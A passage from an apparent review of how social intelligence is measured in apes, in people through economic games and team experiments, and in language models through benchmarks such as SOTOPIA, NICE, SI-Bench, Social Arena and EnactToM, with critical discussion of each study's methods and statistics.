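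Brian Hare and colleagues designed a more natural test, which *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes. A low-ranking chimpanzee watches somebody hide food in an area that it shares with a dominant one. It is more likely to go for the food later if the dominant did not see the hiding. It seems to know what its rival knows. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, denied that experiments like this can show any such thing, and Povinelli later developed the argument with Derek Penn. It runs roughly as follows:

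1. No animal can observe another's mental state. It can observe only cues, such as open eyes, the direction of a body, or who was present when the food appeared.
2. These cues predict behaviour. A dominant that was facing the food during the hiding will usually go and take it.
3. An animal can learn such regularities without any concept of seeing or knowing.
4. An animal that does have those concepts must use the same cues to work out what its rival has seen, and it will make the same prediction.
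5. So if the cues are enough to predict the behaviour, both animals will pass the test.

The third step is probably the weakest, because the number of regularities an animal needs can grow quickly. Suppose that five cues can show that a rival knows about some food, and that an animal can respond in four ways. Separate rules would require 5 × 4 = 20 links between cues and responses. If all five cues feed into one internal state that guides all four responses, 5 + 4 = 9 links are enough. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016) discusses Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" proposal, which describes such a state, as a possible way to settle the dispute.

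Povinelli and Vonk maintain that assuming animals have mental-state concepts doesn't make the explanation simpler. They can accept the sum and still say that the internal state represents something physical, such as an unobstructed line between the rival's eyes and the food. The sum supports the existence of a shared internal state, but it can't show that the state is about minds.

If social intelligence means performance among other agents, the low-ranking chimpanzee deserves the same credit either way, because it gets the food. The difference would matter in unfamiliar situations, where a learned rule may no longer apply. (Shortcut solutions by language models raise the same problem.)

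### False beliefs and eye-tracking

In 2008, Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, but probably do not understand that others can hold false beliefs. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues challenged the second conclusion in 2016. They showed apes a film in which a figure in an ape suit hides in one of two haystacks while a person watches. The person goes away, the figure leaves, and the person comes back to search. An eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked before the search began. The apes tended to look first at the haystack where the person had last seen the figure, even though they had watched the figure leave.

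The apes weren't simply looking where they knew the figure was. But the behaviour-reading argument still applies, because an ape could follow the rule that people search for an object where they last faced it.

Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might not even have needed a rule about people. Ordinary attention and memory could have led them to look at the correct haystack, in which case lifeless objects should have the same effect. Krupenye and colleagues tested this in 2017, and the apes showed no significant tendency to look at the correct place. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but not decisively, because the apes also made far fewer anticipatory looks of any kind, which made an effect harder to detect.

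Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested the behaviour-reading argument in 2019, using a type of test that Heyes and Povinelli had both recommended. Some apes handled an opaque barrier, and others handled one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through close up. All of them then watched a film in which a person stood behind such a barrier while an object was moved and then taken away. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque expected the person to search in the old place. Both groups saw the same cues in the film, so the apes must have drawn on their own experience of whether they could see through the barrier.

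Even if the apes only applied a behavioural rule to what they had learned about which barriers block a line of gaze, as a sceptic can argue, that rule comes close to a concept of seeing because it extends the ape's own experience of seeing to someone else. The test is also hard enough for animals to fail, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) indicates.

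### Mirrors and eye contact

Mirror recognition is a much older test of whether animals can use their own experience. In the usual version, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, the researcher marks an animal's face in a spot it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it uses the reflection to touch the mark. Gallup thought the test was relevant to social life because an animal aware of its own mental states could use them to infer those of others.

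An animal can pass the mirror test by connecting the reflection with its own body, without thinking about mental states. The test involves no other agent, so it can't measure how well the animal responds to one. Orangutans pass although they live fairly solitary lives, and Humphrey asked in 1976 what use the skill is to an ape. Failure is just as hard to interpret, since the animal may rely on smell or not care about the mark on its body.

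Eye contact is social, but its meaning varies by species. It is often friendly between people, but many monkeys treat a stare as a threat, so a socially skilled monkey may do better to look away. A tester who awards points for eye contact is assuming that it means the same thing to the animal as it does to people.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object to task lists in general because the tasks don't follow from a definition of social intelligence, and this objection also applies to both tasks here. Such a task could still be useful if it predicted how well animals do among others, but to test this, researchers would first need a separate measure of how well the animals do.

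## Social skill as payoff and contribution in economics

Economists can score people by results, such as how much a player earns in a game or how much better a team does when a particular person joins it, so they mostly skip the question of which tasks count as social. Scoring by results is close to defining social intelligence as performance among other agents. But economists usually start from game theory, which doesn't by itself provide a measure of anyone's skill.

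### Why an equilibrium is not a score

Game theorists work out what players should do when everyone's result depends on everyone's choices. They usually assume that all the players are rational, that they all know this, that they all know that they all know it, and so on. Then they look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the most common kind, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

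An equilibrium shows which strategies are stable, but not how well a given person would do against their actual opponents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo note that game theory doesn't aim to evaluate social intelligence, and that an interesting game can make a poor test. If the equilibrium is easy to find, everyone finds it and scores about the same. If the player positions are unequal, the score depends partly on which position a player gets.

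In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists also call it the beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by picking the faces that other readers will like best. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and there is no point in guessing higher. If nobody guesses above 67, the target can't exceed 44. The argument repeats until only 0 remains, so in the Nash equilibrium everybody guesses 0.

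Real people rarely start there. Level-k reasoning is a simple model of what they do instead, in which each player thinks exactly one step further than they expect the others to.

| Level | Expects the others to average | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no expectation) | At random, so 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 33 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 |

Rosemarie Nagel ran the first experiments with this game in 1995. According to *Exploring a Dualism of Human Rationality*, people mostly reasoned one or two steps ahead and approached 0 only through learning.

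More steps of reasoning don't always produce a better guess. Suppose ten people play. Five guess 50, three guess 33, one guesses 22 and one guesses 0. The average is 37.1 and the target is 24.7, so 22 wins, and the equilibrium guess of 0 misses by almost as much as 50 does. Now suppose the eight who guessed 50 or 33 have played before and all guess 5. The target drops to about 4, and 22 is now the worst guess of the ten. To win, a player needs an accurate idea of how far these particular opponents will reason.

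### Strategic IQ

Researchers have defined strategic IQ, a score for this skill, in two ways. *Self-referential thinking and equilibrium as states of mind in games* (Bhatt and Camerer, 2005) based it on how much each of 16 participants earned over eight games from their choices and from accurate beliefs about the other players. *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex* (Coricelli and Nagel, 2009) based it on how far a person's guesses in the guessing game fell from the target across all rounds. A smaller distance meant a higher strategic IQ.

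Both versions compare a player with the people actually playing, not with the equilibrium, but they can give different results. A player who always misses the prize by one point has an excellent distance score but earns nothing. Distance is probably less noisy because near misses count, but earnings better fit a definition based on reward.

In *The neural basis of bounded rational behavior*, Coricelli and Nagel scanned participants' brains while they played in groups of ten. In some rounds participants faced nine other people, and in others a computer that picked nine numbers at random. The computer rounds kept the same rules and arithmetic but removed any need to think about other minds. The best reply to random numbers is roughly the level-1 guess, and the researchers report that everyone played close to it in these rounds. Against people, seven participants switched to level 2 or higher.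 Ten stayed at or near level 1, as if people also chose at random, and three behaved rather randomly.

Strategic IQ did not correlate with accuracy on a separate multiplication task, and Coricelli and Nagel conclude that it is independent of cognitive or calculation skills. The result does not support a conclusion that broad, because with 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and multiplying by two thirds uses only a small part of a person's cognitive ability.

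A larger study suggests that general intelligence matters a good deal. In *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024) had 141 students play a version of the game repeatedly in groups of three, and tested their fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, here visual patterns) and their judgement about situations at work. Both predicted deeper level-k reasoning, but the effect of judgement was about half as large. When both were in the same model, fluid intelligence kept its effect, while that of judgement shrank and was no longer significant.

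But deeper reasoning doesn't always lead to success. Students with higher fluid intelligence guessed 0 more often, while students with better judgement guessed it less often. Guessing 0 often loses while other players' guesses are still falling toward 0, so the students with better judgement may have had a more realistic view of their opponents.

The scanner results don't settle whether strategic IQ reflects reasoning about other minds. It correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is also active when people think about what others are thinking. This area did not respond to the calculation task. However, *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* reports that people with damage to this area earned similar rewards in a strategic game to people without it, and reasoned about others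 in comparable ways, but more slowly. *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making* reports that the complexity of a repeated game affected activity only in a network that people typically use for demanding tasks they do alone.

### What one person adds to a team

A team's score belongs to all of its members, so it can't show who was responsible. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, dealt with this by repeatedly moving people between teams at random. Their method works like this:

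1. Each person does three tasks alone: memorising words, images and stories; finding the highest value of a hidden function by trial and error; and completing visual patterns.
2. The researchers form random teams of three, which do group versions of the same tasks. Each team gets one person from the top, middle and bottom third of the solo scores, so that the teams start out roughly equal.
3. For each task, the researchers predict the team's score from its members' solo scores and find the surplus, which can be negative:

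   team score = weight × sum of members' solo scores + surplus

4. They average each team's surplus over the three tasks.
5. They repeat this with new teams, and average the surplus over all of a person's teams, up to four. The result is that person's team-player index.

Suppose that one person's four teams have surpluses of 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, which average to an index of 0.2. We could infer little about this person from the first surplus alone, because it might be due to either teammate or to how the three got on. The average is more informative because this person is the only member all four teams share. A chess grandmaster who joins a chess team raises its score but not necessarily its surplus, because the prediction already accounts for the grandmaster's chess skill.

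Of the 434 people who completed the solo tests, 255 joined enough teams to be included in the final analysis, which covered 343 teams. They came from a Harvard laboratory's pool of volunteers, about two-thirds of them students. Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised a team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as the same advantage in task skill. In simulations where team players made no difference, an effect this large appeared less than 3% of the time. Without the adjustment for solo skill, the estimated effect was 0.24 standard deviations.

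Weidmann and Deming then looked for traits that predicted a high index. They measured IQ with the visual patterns. To measure the ability to read emotions, they used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose which of four words best fits a photograph of eyes.

| Correlation with a person's contribution | After adjusting for solo skill | Without adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.05 | 0.37 |
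| Reading emotions from eyes | 0.16 | 0.30 |

After the adjustment, only the correlation with reading emotions was statistically significant. Gender, age, education and the three personality traits tested didn't predict the index.

The correlation with IQ is near zero partly because the IQ test was also the solo version of the patterns task, so the adjustment had already removed some of IQ's effect. The small correlation with reading emotions may understate the true relationship, because each person's index is based on only four teams and is therefore noisy.

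As a further check, 85 of the teams also did a code-breaking task that was not used to calculate the index. Teams with a higher average index did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.185). Teams with at least one strong team player did significantly better. Weidmann and Deming also conclude that social skills predict team performance about as well as IQ. They base this on a measure combining the index and the eyes test, which predicted code-breaking scores almost equally well (0.21, against 0.22 for IQ). That comparison was exploratory and used the same 85 teams, so it is much less certain than the finding that team players exist.

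Team players may help partly by getting their teammates to try harder. On the patterns task, 5% of teams with a strong team player finished early, compared with 13% of other teams, and teams that finished early did worse. On the memory task, most teams had each person memorise a different part of the material, yet people still remembered more when their teammates were good at reading emotions. Weidmann and Deming found no evidence that socially skilled teams divided the work more sensibly. All participants who finished were paid $100 however well their teams did, so effort could vary a lot. A bonus for good results might have made team players less valuable.

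### Leading and working with AI

Such experiments are expensive to run because several people have to be available at the same time. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether AI could replace the teammates. Each of 249 people led six teams of three humans and six teams of three AI followers, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a rare fish and the virus it had caught. No member had all the clues, so the leader had to question the followers and put the answers together. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%.

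People who led humans well also led AI well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81 after correction for random error, and still 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving similar puzzles alone. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their followers, but they didn't write more words. The AI version cost $23 per participant and the human version $114.

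So AI followers were good substitutes for human ones on this task. The correlation is weaker evidence of general leadership skill, because both halves of the experiment used the same kind of puzzle, and being good at extracting clues would raise both scores. Weidmann and colleagues say a crucial next step is to check the scores against leaders' success in real jobs.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied AI as a partner, using data on 667 people. Their statistical model accounts for the difficulty of each problem and estimates two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, raised it by 23. The two abilities were distinct, and people with better theory of mind did better with AI but not when working alone.

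A valid test of social ability should produce this pattern. Theory of mind may help with a chatbot because a person who keeps track of what a partner knows will probably also give a chatbot clearer requests. Consistent with this, Riedl and Weidmann found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with how much a user was taking the AI's perspective at that moment.

### Intelligence and repeated cooperation

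Other experiments make no attempt to remove general intelligence from the score. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say that both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting always pays more. But suppose that there is a 75% chance of another round each time, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and that the other player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. The two options are then worth:

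always cooperate: 3 × 4 = 12

always defect: 5 + (1 × 3) = 8

Defecting gains 2 in the first round and loses 6 over the later ones. A player has to foresee the later loss and resist the immediate gain.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play repeated games in two groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Over time, the more intelligent group cooperated much more. The effect was strong in games with a trade-off between short-run gains and long-run losses. Since mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, general intelligence raised what these people could earn from one another.

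This doesn't show that an intelligent person would earn more than a less intelligent one with the same partners, because people in the more intelligent group also had more intelligent partners. Pairs of unequal intelligence can do badly. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about one another's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted less intelligent partners less. In a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, which disrupted coordination when the difference in payoffs was small.

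### Random partners and solo scores

Random assignment handles the problem of partners well, because nobody can keep a high score for long through lucky teammates. The average over many teams resembles the average over line-ups in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition.

Adjusting for solo skill is harder. It can remove too little, because solo tests are imperfect and whatever they miss looks like social skill. Weidmann and Deming's estimate of the team-player effect stayed between about 0.11 and 0.16 under several ways of allowing for this, which is reassuring. The adjustment can also remove too much. If someone understands teammates well because they reason well about everything, it removes that understanding from their score, which is fair only if social intelligence is supposed to exclude general intelligence. The adjustment also requires a task that people can do alone. A prisoner's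 dilemma has no solo version, although playing against a computer that chooses at random, like Coricelli and Nagel's, can serve as a rough substitute.

The range of tasks is also narrow. Weidmann and Deming's teams worked on puzzles with objective scores, and their members all wanted the same result. In the guessing game, everyone wants to beat everyone else. None of these experiments tested the same people in both settings, so we can't rule out that a good team player is a poor negotiator.

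Nearly all the co-players were people, too, often students, and a skill that works on them may not work on other agents. For example, Weidmann, Xu and Deming found that leaders who expressed more positive emotion got clearly better results from human teams, but the link was weaker and less reliable when the followers were AI.

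## How language models are tested for social intelligence

A language model can take most written tests of social intelligence the same way a person would, and it can also hold a conversation or play a game. Researchers have tested models in all of these ways, with tasks ranging from naming a stranger's emotion to bargaining over furniture.

### Four kinds of task

The simplest task is to answer a question about a story. In one item from a test written for people, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

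In other tests, the model chooses or ranks responses. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an item about a first meeting, in which the model ranks three ways to behave from best to worst. One is to bow at 180 degrees, although a 90-degree bow already brings the back level with the floor. All the models found the best option, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always put the bow second, while 71% of people put it last. GPT-5.5 explained the bow as an expression of politeness.

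In a third kind of task, the model writes a single reply. In an example from *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two former colleagues meet for coffee. Alex left to start a company and has just raised money, while Jamie stayed and now faces a reorganisation. Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m., and the model has to write what Alex thinks, then what Alex says and does. There is no answer key, so people compare two models' replies and vote.

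Finally, a test can have a model pursue a goal over many turns. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) has one agent offer an antique chair for $100 and another consider buying it. The seller's secret goal is to get $90, and the buyer's is to pay $80. They alternate speaking, gesturing or acting for up to 20 turns. At most one of them can fully succeed, and how well the seller does depends on who the buyer is.

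Of these four examples, only the chair sale has a co-player. Alfonso and Jamie never respond to anything the model does, so the items about them can't directly measure how well the model performs among other agents.

### What the benchmarks count as social intelligence

The definitions differ as much as the tasks. The table also includes *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025), which uses real chats from a Chinese social networking app.

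| Benchmark | Social intelligence is | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA, by Zhou and colleagues | Partly the ability to achieve and balance complex social goals | Goal completion, believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, relationships, social rules, material benefits |
| SI-Bench, by Huang and colleagues | Understanding others and acting wisely in human relations (Thorndike's definition) | Five aspects of reasoning, and the reply |
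| NICE, by Qi and colleagues | The capacity to understand, integrate into and adapt to social environments | Four categories (cognition, interaction, experience and norms), split into 11 dimensions |
| Social Arena, by Wang and colleagues | Inferring mental states and behaving appropriately while staying in role | Role-playing, mental-state reasoning, behavioural reasoning |

NICE and Social Arena each claim to be the first systematic and comprehensive benchmark of social intelligence in AI, but they divide the ability differently. Learning from observation and feedback carries 16% of the weight in NICE and is not one of Social Arena's three parts. Staying in character is one of the three, while its nearest equivalent in NICE, self-consistency, carries 5%. NICE treats moral judgement as a separate dimension, whereas Social Arena includes it in the judgement of behaviour and warns annotators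 against rewarding sympathy for somebody who has cheated or stolen.

Qi and colleagues built their list more carefully than most. They reviewed theories of human social intelligence and consulted 23 experts through interviews, ratings, discussion and weighting. The result is good evidence of what experts count as social, but it doesn't show that the 11 scores measure 11 different abilities, or that the abilities belong together. Psychologists also chose sensible-looking items for their tests of people, but scores on those tests were only weakly related.

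Huang and colleagues had to define "wisely" to score it. A reply gets 10 points only if it actively steers the conversation and conveys "social value and personal charisma". A fluent, harmless but passive reply gets 5. This rule is clear enough to apply, but it would give a lower score to someone who sensibly ignores a provocation.

### Human tests given to language models

Language models do very well on emotional intelligence tests designed for people. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five such tests, ten times each. The Alfonso item comes from one of these tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

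| Test | What the test taker does | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| STEU | Works out an emotion or its cause | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names two emotions from a longer description | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GECo Regulation | Chooses helpful thoughts about a problem at work | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| GECo Management | Chooses how to deal with an upset colleague or client | 0.75 | 0.45 |

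Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) had already reported such a result for judging social situations in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. According to *ToMBench* (2024), some earlier studies found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories, but others contradicted them and raised the worry that models were exploiting accidental cues in the text.

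The human averages make the models' lead look somewhat too large. Schlegel and colleagues later gave the original tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 people recruited online, who averaged 62%. The models may also have seen the answers in training, since the items of three of the tests are available online. But the lead was at least as large on GECo Regulation, whose items are under copyright, so memorisation is probably not the main explanation.

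The models also tended to miss the same items as people (a correlation of 0.46 across 105 items). Schlegel and colleagues suggest that people and models may use the cues in the text in similar ways. The correlation could also arise because some items have debatable answer keys, which would lower both groups' scores on those items.

The scores are good evidence that these models can apply what experts know about emotions to short, clear descriptions, but much weaker evidence of social intelligence in general. Even among the people recruited online, four of the five tests had low internal consistency (0.41 to 0.57), and scores on one emotional-intelligence test correlated with scores on another at only 0.32 on average. A model's score has even less support than a person's, because there is no comparable evidence on whether models that do well on these tests also treat upset people well. Schlegel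 and colleagues note that real emotional situations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that small changes to a prompt can disrupt a model's performance.

### A small lead and an uncertain weakness

NICE compares people and models on a wider range of social items. It has 137 ranking items set in Chinese contexts. A ranking counts as correct only if all three positions are right, so random guessing would score about 0.17. Five leading models from early 2026 averaged 0.751, and 14 Chinese-speaking adults averaged 0.704.

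Qi and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but their calculation treats three runs each of five models as 15 separate cases. The models were set to pick their most probable output, so the repeat runs add little information. Scores also varied by model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.788 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.711, about the same as the people.

Communication was the only one of the 11 dimensions on which people clearly outscored the models, by 0.518 to 0.428. It was also every model's lowest-scoring dimension, and the two models with the best overall scores had the lowest communication scores. Qi and colleagues conclude that communication is a relatively independent skill that current training may not reliably improve.

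That conclusion rests on 12 items, which cover six aspects of communication. On the items about multi-turn conversation, the models trailed people by 52 percentage points on average, but Claude Opus 4.7 got every one right and Qwen3.6-plus got none. The 95% interval for the overall communication gap runs from less than 1 point to 17, which is weak evidence of a gap when it is one of 11 comparisons. People did worst on communication too, and the specialists who checked the items gave this dimension its lowest rating for reliability, meaning clear wording and a stable correct ranking. The models may have a real weakness in communication, but some of the items may also be unclear.

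### Understanding and replying

SI-Bench scores how well a model understands the other person separately from how well it replies, since a bad reply could come from misreading them or from reading them correctly and answering clumsily. Each chat ends with a difficult message, such as a sarcastic remark, a rejection or a test of commitment. The model explains what lies behind the message and what its reply should achieve, then writes the reply. Three annotators score each part as 0, 5 or 10.

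Huang and colleagues collected 2,221 chats and scored eight models on 312 of them. The table compares the best model with a human expert.

| Average score out of 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's motivation | 8.04 | 5.68 |
| The cause of that motivation | 8.01 | 5.41 |
| The other person's emotional attitude | 9.06 | 6.99 |
| What the reply should achieve | 8.22 | 7.68 |
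| Communication strategy | 6.99 | 7.11 |
| The reply itself, written directly | 5.94 | 6.40 |

The model scores much higher than the human expert when explaining the other person, but it has no lead when it has to act. The human expert was a single graduate student, so the table can't show how models compare with people in general. The scoring of reasoning may also favour models, because it gives full marks for depth and the models wrote longer, more detailed analyses than the student.

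Writing out their reasoning first didn't reliably help the models reply better. For all eight models, annotators preferred the direct reply more often than the one written after reasoning. In one case, a model's reasoning included a plan to "shift the topic", and the reply did so too literally, while the direct reply moved the conversation on naturally. GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 Max and Claude 4 Opus still got higher average scores after reasoning, so Huang and colleagues' claim that reasoning consistently made replies worse is a little too strong.

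Wang and colleagues, using a much larger set of human judgements, similarly report that every model they tested is much weaker at behavioural reasoning than at social understanding. Their test, Social Arena, has 15 models, 5,702 scenarios and 17,676 human votes. At least three annotators compare each pair of responses, and the majority verdicts determine the models' Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players from their wins and losses. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao-Seed-1.8 ranked highest.

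The votes compare one model's behaviour with another's, so they can't establish that models behave worse than they understand. The evidence for that comes from the annotators' written comments. Six of the ten most common topics concerned behaviour, and most of the comments on them were negative. But annotators may comment on behaviour more because they care about it more. Comments on mental-state reasoning were also overwhelmingly negative, which doesn't suggest that the models had mastered understanding. SI-Bench is much smaller but is better evidence for the gap, because it scores both understanding and behaviour and compares the scores with a person's.

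Social Arena is more convincing when it argues that human judges are needed. Wang and colleagues had four language models judge 152 of the comparisons by choosing "A", "B", "both good" or "both poor". The models matched the experts' label 43% to 45% of the time, while human annotators matched it 84% of the time.

### Is social ability separate from problem solving?

Wang and colleagues also claim that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem solving, meaning that a model's ability at one indicates little about its ability at the other. They report that Qwen3.5-397B performs about as well as Qwen3-Max on science, coding and agent benchmarks but much worse on Social Arena. The same is true of GLM-5 compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

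Two pairs can't support this claim. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and some would look like this even if the two abilities were closely related. Suppose that social and problem-solving scores had a correlation of 0.8 and followed a normal distribution. Among models with identical problem-solving scores, the spread in social scores would still be

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

of the spread among all models. It would then be easy to find two models that tie on coding and differ a lot socially.

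The rest of the leaderboard points the other way, if anywhere. Three of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think, are at the bottom, as one would expect if general ability helped. The two pairs do show that problem-solving scores don't fully determine social ones, which is a far weaker claim. To test the stronger one, researchers would need problem-solving scores for all 15 models and the correlation between the two rankings. (There are also methods for separating abilities within a test.)

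### Goals over many turns

SOTOPIA made it common to test models in whole conversations, but its 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 4.85 out of 10 for reaching its goals when talking to people, while people talking to one another scored 6.15. The comparison used 20 tasks that Zhou and colleagues had picked because they were hard for GPT-4, so the gap exaggerates its general weakness. But GPT-4 also made some basic mistakes. As a buyer with a target of $454, it sometimes opened by offering that amount, so bargaining could only push the price above it. A person with the same task opened at $400.

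Weak partners also lowered a model's score. In one task, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Both failed because Llama 2 kept failing to answer the question, even after GPT-4 pointed this out. Although the result is fair for the pair, it is misleading about GPT-4 alone. This is one reason other researchers hold contests with co-players that were not used in training.

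The usual overall score is the average of the scores on all seven dimensions in the table of definitions. An agent that misses its goal can therefore make up the lost points by learning a lot about its partner. If social intelligence means earning reward among other agents, that information should count only when it helps the agent earn reward.

Zhou and colleagues mostly used GPT-4 as the judge. For model-generated conversations, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.71 for reaching a goal but only 0.22 for keeping secrets. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) then used GPT-4's ratings to train social agents, which risks teaching them whatever GPT-4 rates highly. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) notes that several earlier studies had tested only on SOTOPIA and its hard tasks.

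Later versions of SOTOPIA use harder settings. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many episodes together and finds that models with a simple memory get worse at reaching their goals as the episodes go on, while people continue to do well. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) focuses on privacy and managing information among several agents.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

If an opponent in rock, paper, scissors always plays rock, anyone who can predict the next move will start playing paper after a few rounds. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) reports that some language models predicted rock almost every time but still played all three moves about equally.

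Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict a partner, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner. Tests for people usually measure only the literal kind, on the assumption that people will use their predictions when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for language models, so most theory-of-mind benchmarks for these models are "broken".

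They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's move. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is the reward that the best possible player would have earned against this partner minus the reward that the model did earn:

regret = (*r*₁\* − *r*₁) + (*r*₂\* − *r*₂) + … + (*r*ₜ\* − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\* is the best player's reward in each round and *r* is the model's. If a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a model that plays rock, paper and scissors once each against an opponent that always plays rock earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Playing paper three times would have earned 3, so the model's regret is 3, or 1 per round.

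The models played 100 rounds against a partner that always made the same move. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret each model would have had by playing the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
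| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted as well as the simple program but played about as badly as random choice. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason step by step, predicted less well but played excellently. However, it did badly against a partner that reacted to its previous move, with a regret of 0.91 per round compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

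These models are old, so their scores are not a reliable guide to what current models can do. The distinction between predicting and playing still holds, because a single model that predicts well but plays badly shows that a high prediction score doesn't guarantee good play.

Playing all three moves equally often is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and it protects a player against the cleverest possible opponent. But it gains nothing from an opponent who always plays rock, just as guessing 0 in the guessing game loses when the other players guess high. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play may suit a closed system of AI agents, but they don't think it suits one where AI deals with people or with agents that play imperfectly. They also accept that prediction alone may be enough when an AI only advises people.

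A bigger problem is that regret also depends on abilities that aren't social. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B exactly what its partner would play next, its regret was still 0.24 per round, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the partner's habits. The model didn't have to infer anything about its partner and only had to work out which move would beat the one it was told. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of play. A bad functional score may therefore reflect poor ordinary reasoning, much as the dribbling robot's failures reflected poor balance.

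Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tried to screen out such failures. They put several agents in a simulated house, where each has private information, may be confined to certain rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might move a bowl and have to tell another that can't see it. Before accepting a task, the researchers ran it with all the private information shared among the agents. If the agents still failed, the problem lay in moving around or handling objects, and the researchers rejected the task.

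On the hard tasks, none of seven models succeeded at any task in all three attempts, though they correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. The 45% doesn't require three correct answers in a row, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Counting each attempt separately, Gemini Pro completed the task in 7% of attempts and answered the questions correctly in 63%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this difference the "knowing-doing gap".

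The apparent size of the gap depends on how researchers choose the tasks. An AI agent wrote the hard tasks using examples, 90% of which were tasks that current models had failed, so low completion rates were to be expected. For the standard tasks, 80% of the examples were ones that models had failed. On these standard tasks, Gemini Pro completed 39% of its attempts but answered the questions correctly in only 28%. Juneja and colleagues found the same reversal for Gemini Flash, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures.

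## Why a test of one ability also demands others

Most tests of social ability need a precaution like the EnactToM screening, in which Juneja and colleagues threw out tasks that agents failed for non-social reasons. The argument for this applies equally to robot soccer, written questions and ape experiments:

1. To test social ability, somebody has to present a social situation to an agent and record what the agent does about it.
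2. Taking in the situation and acting on it require other abilities, such as language, memory, spatial reasoning or motor control.
3. The score depends on every ability that the task requires.
4. So the score alone doesn't show how much social ability the agent has.

### Objections to the argument

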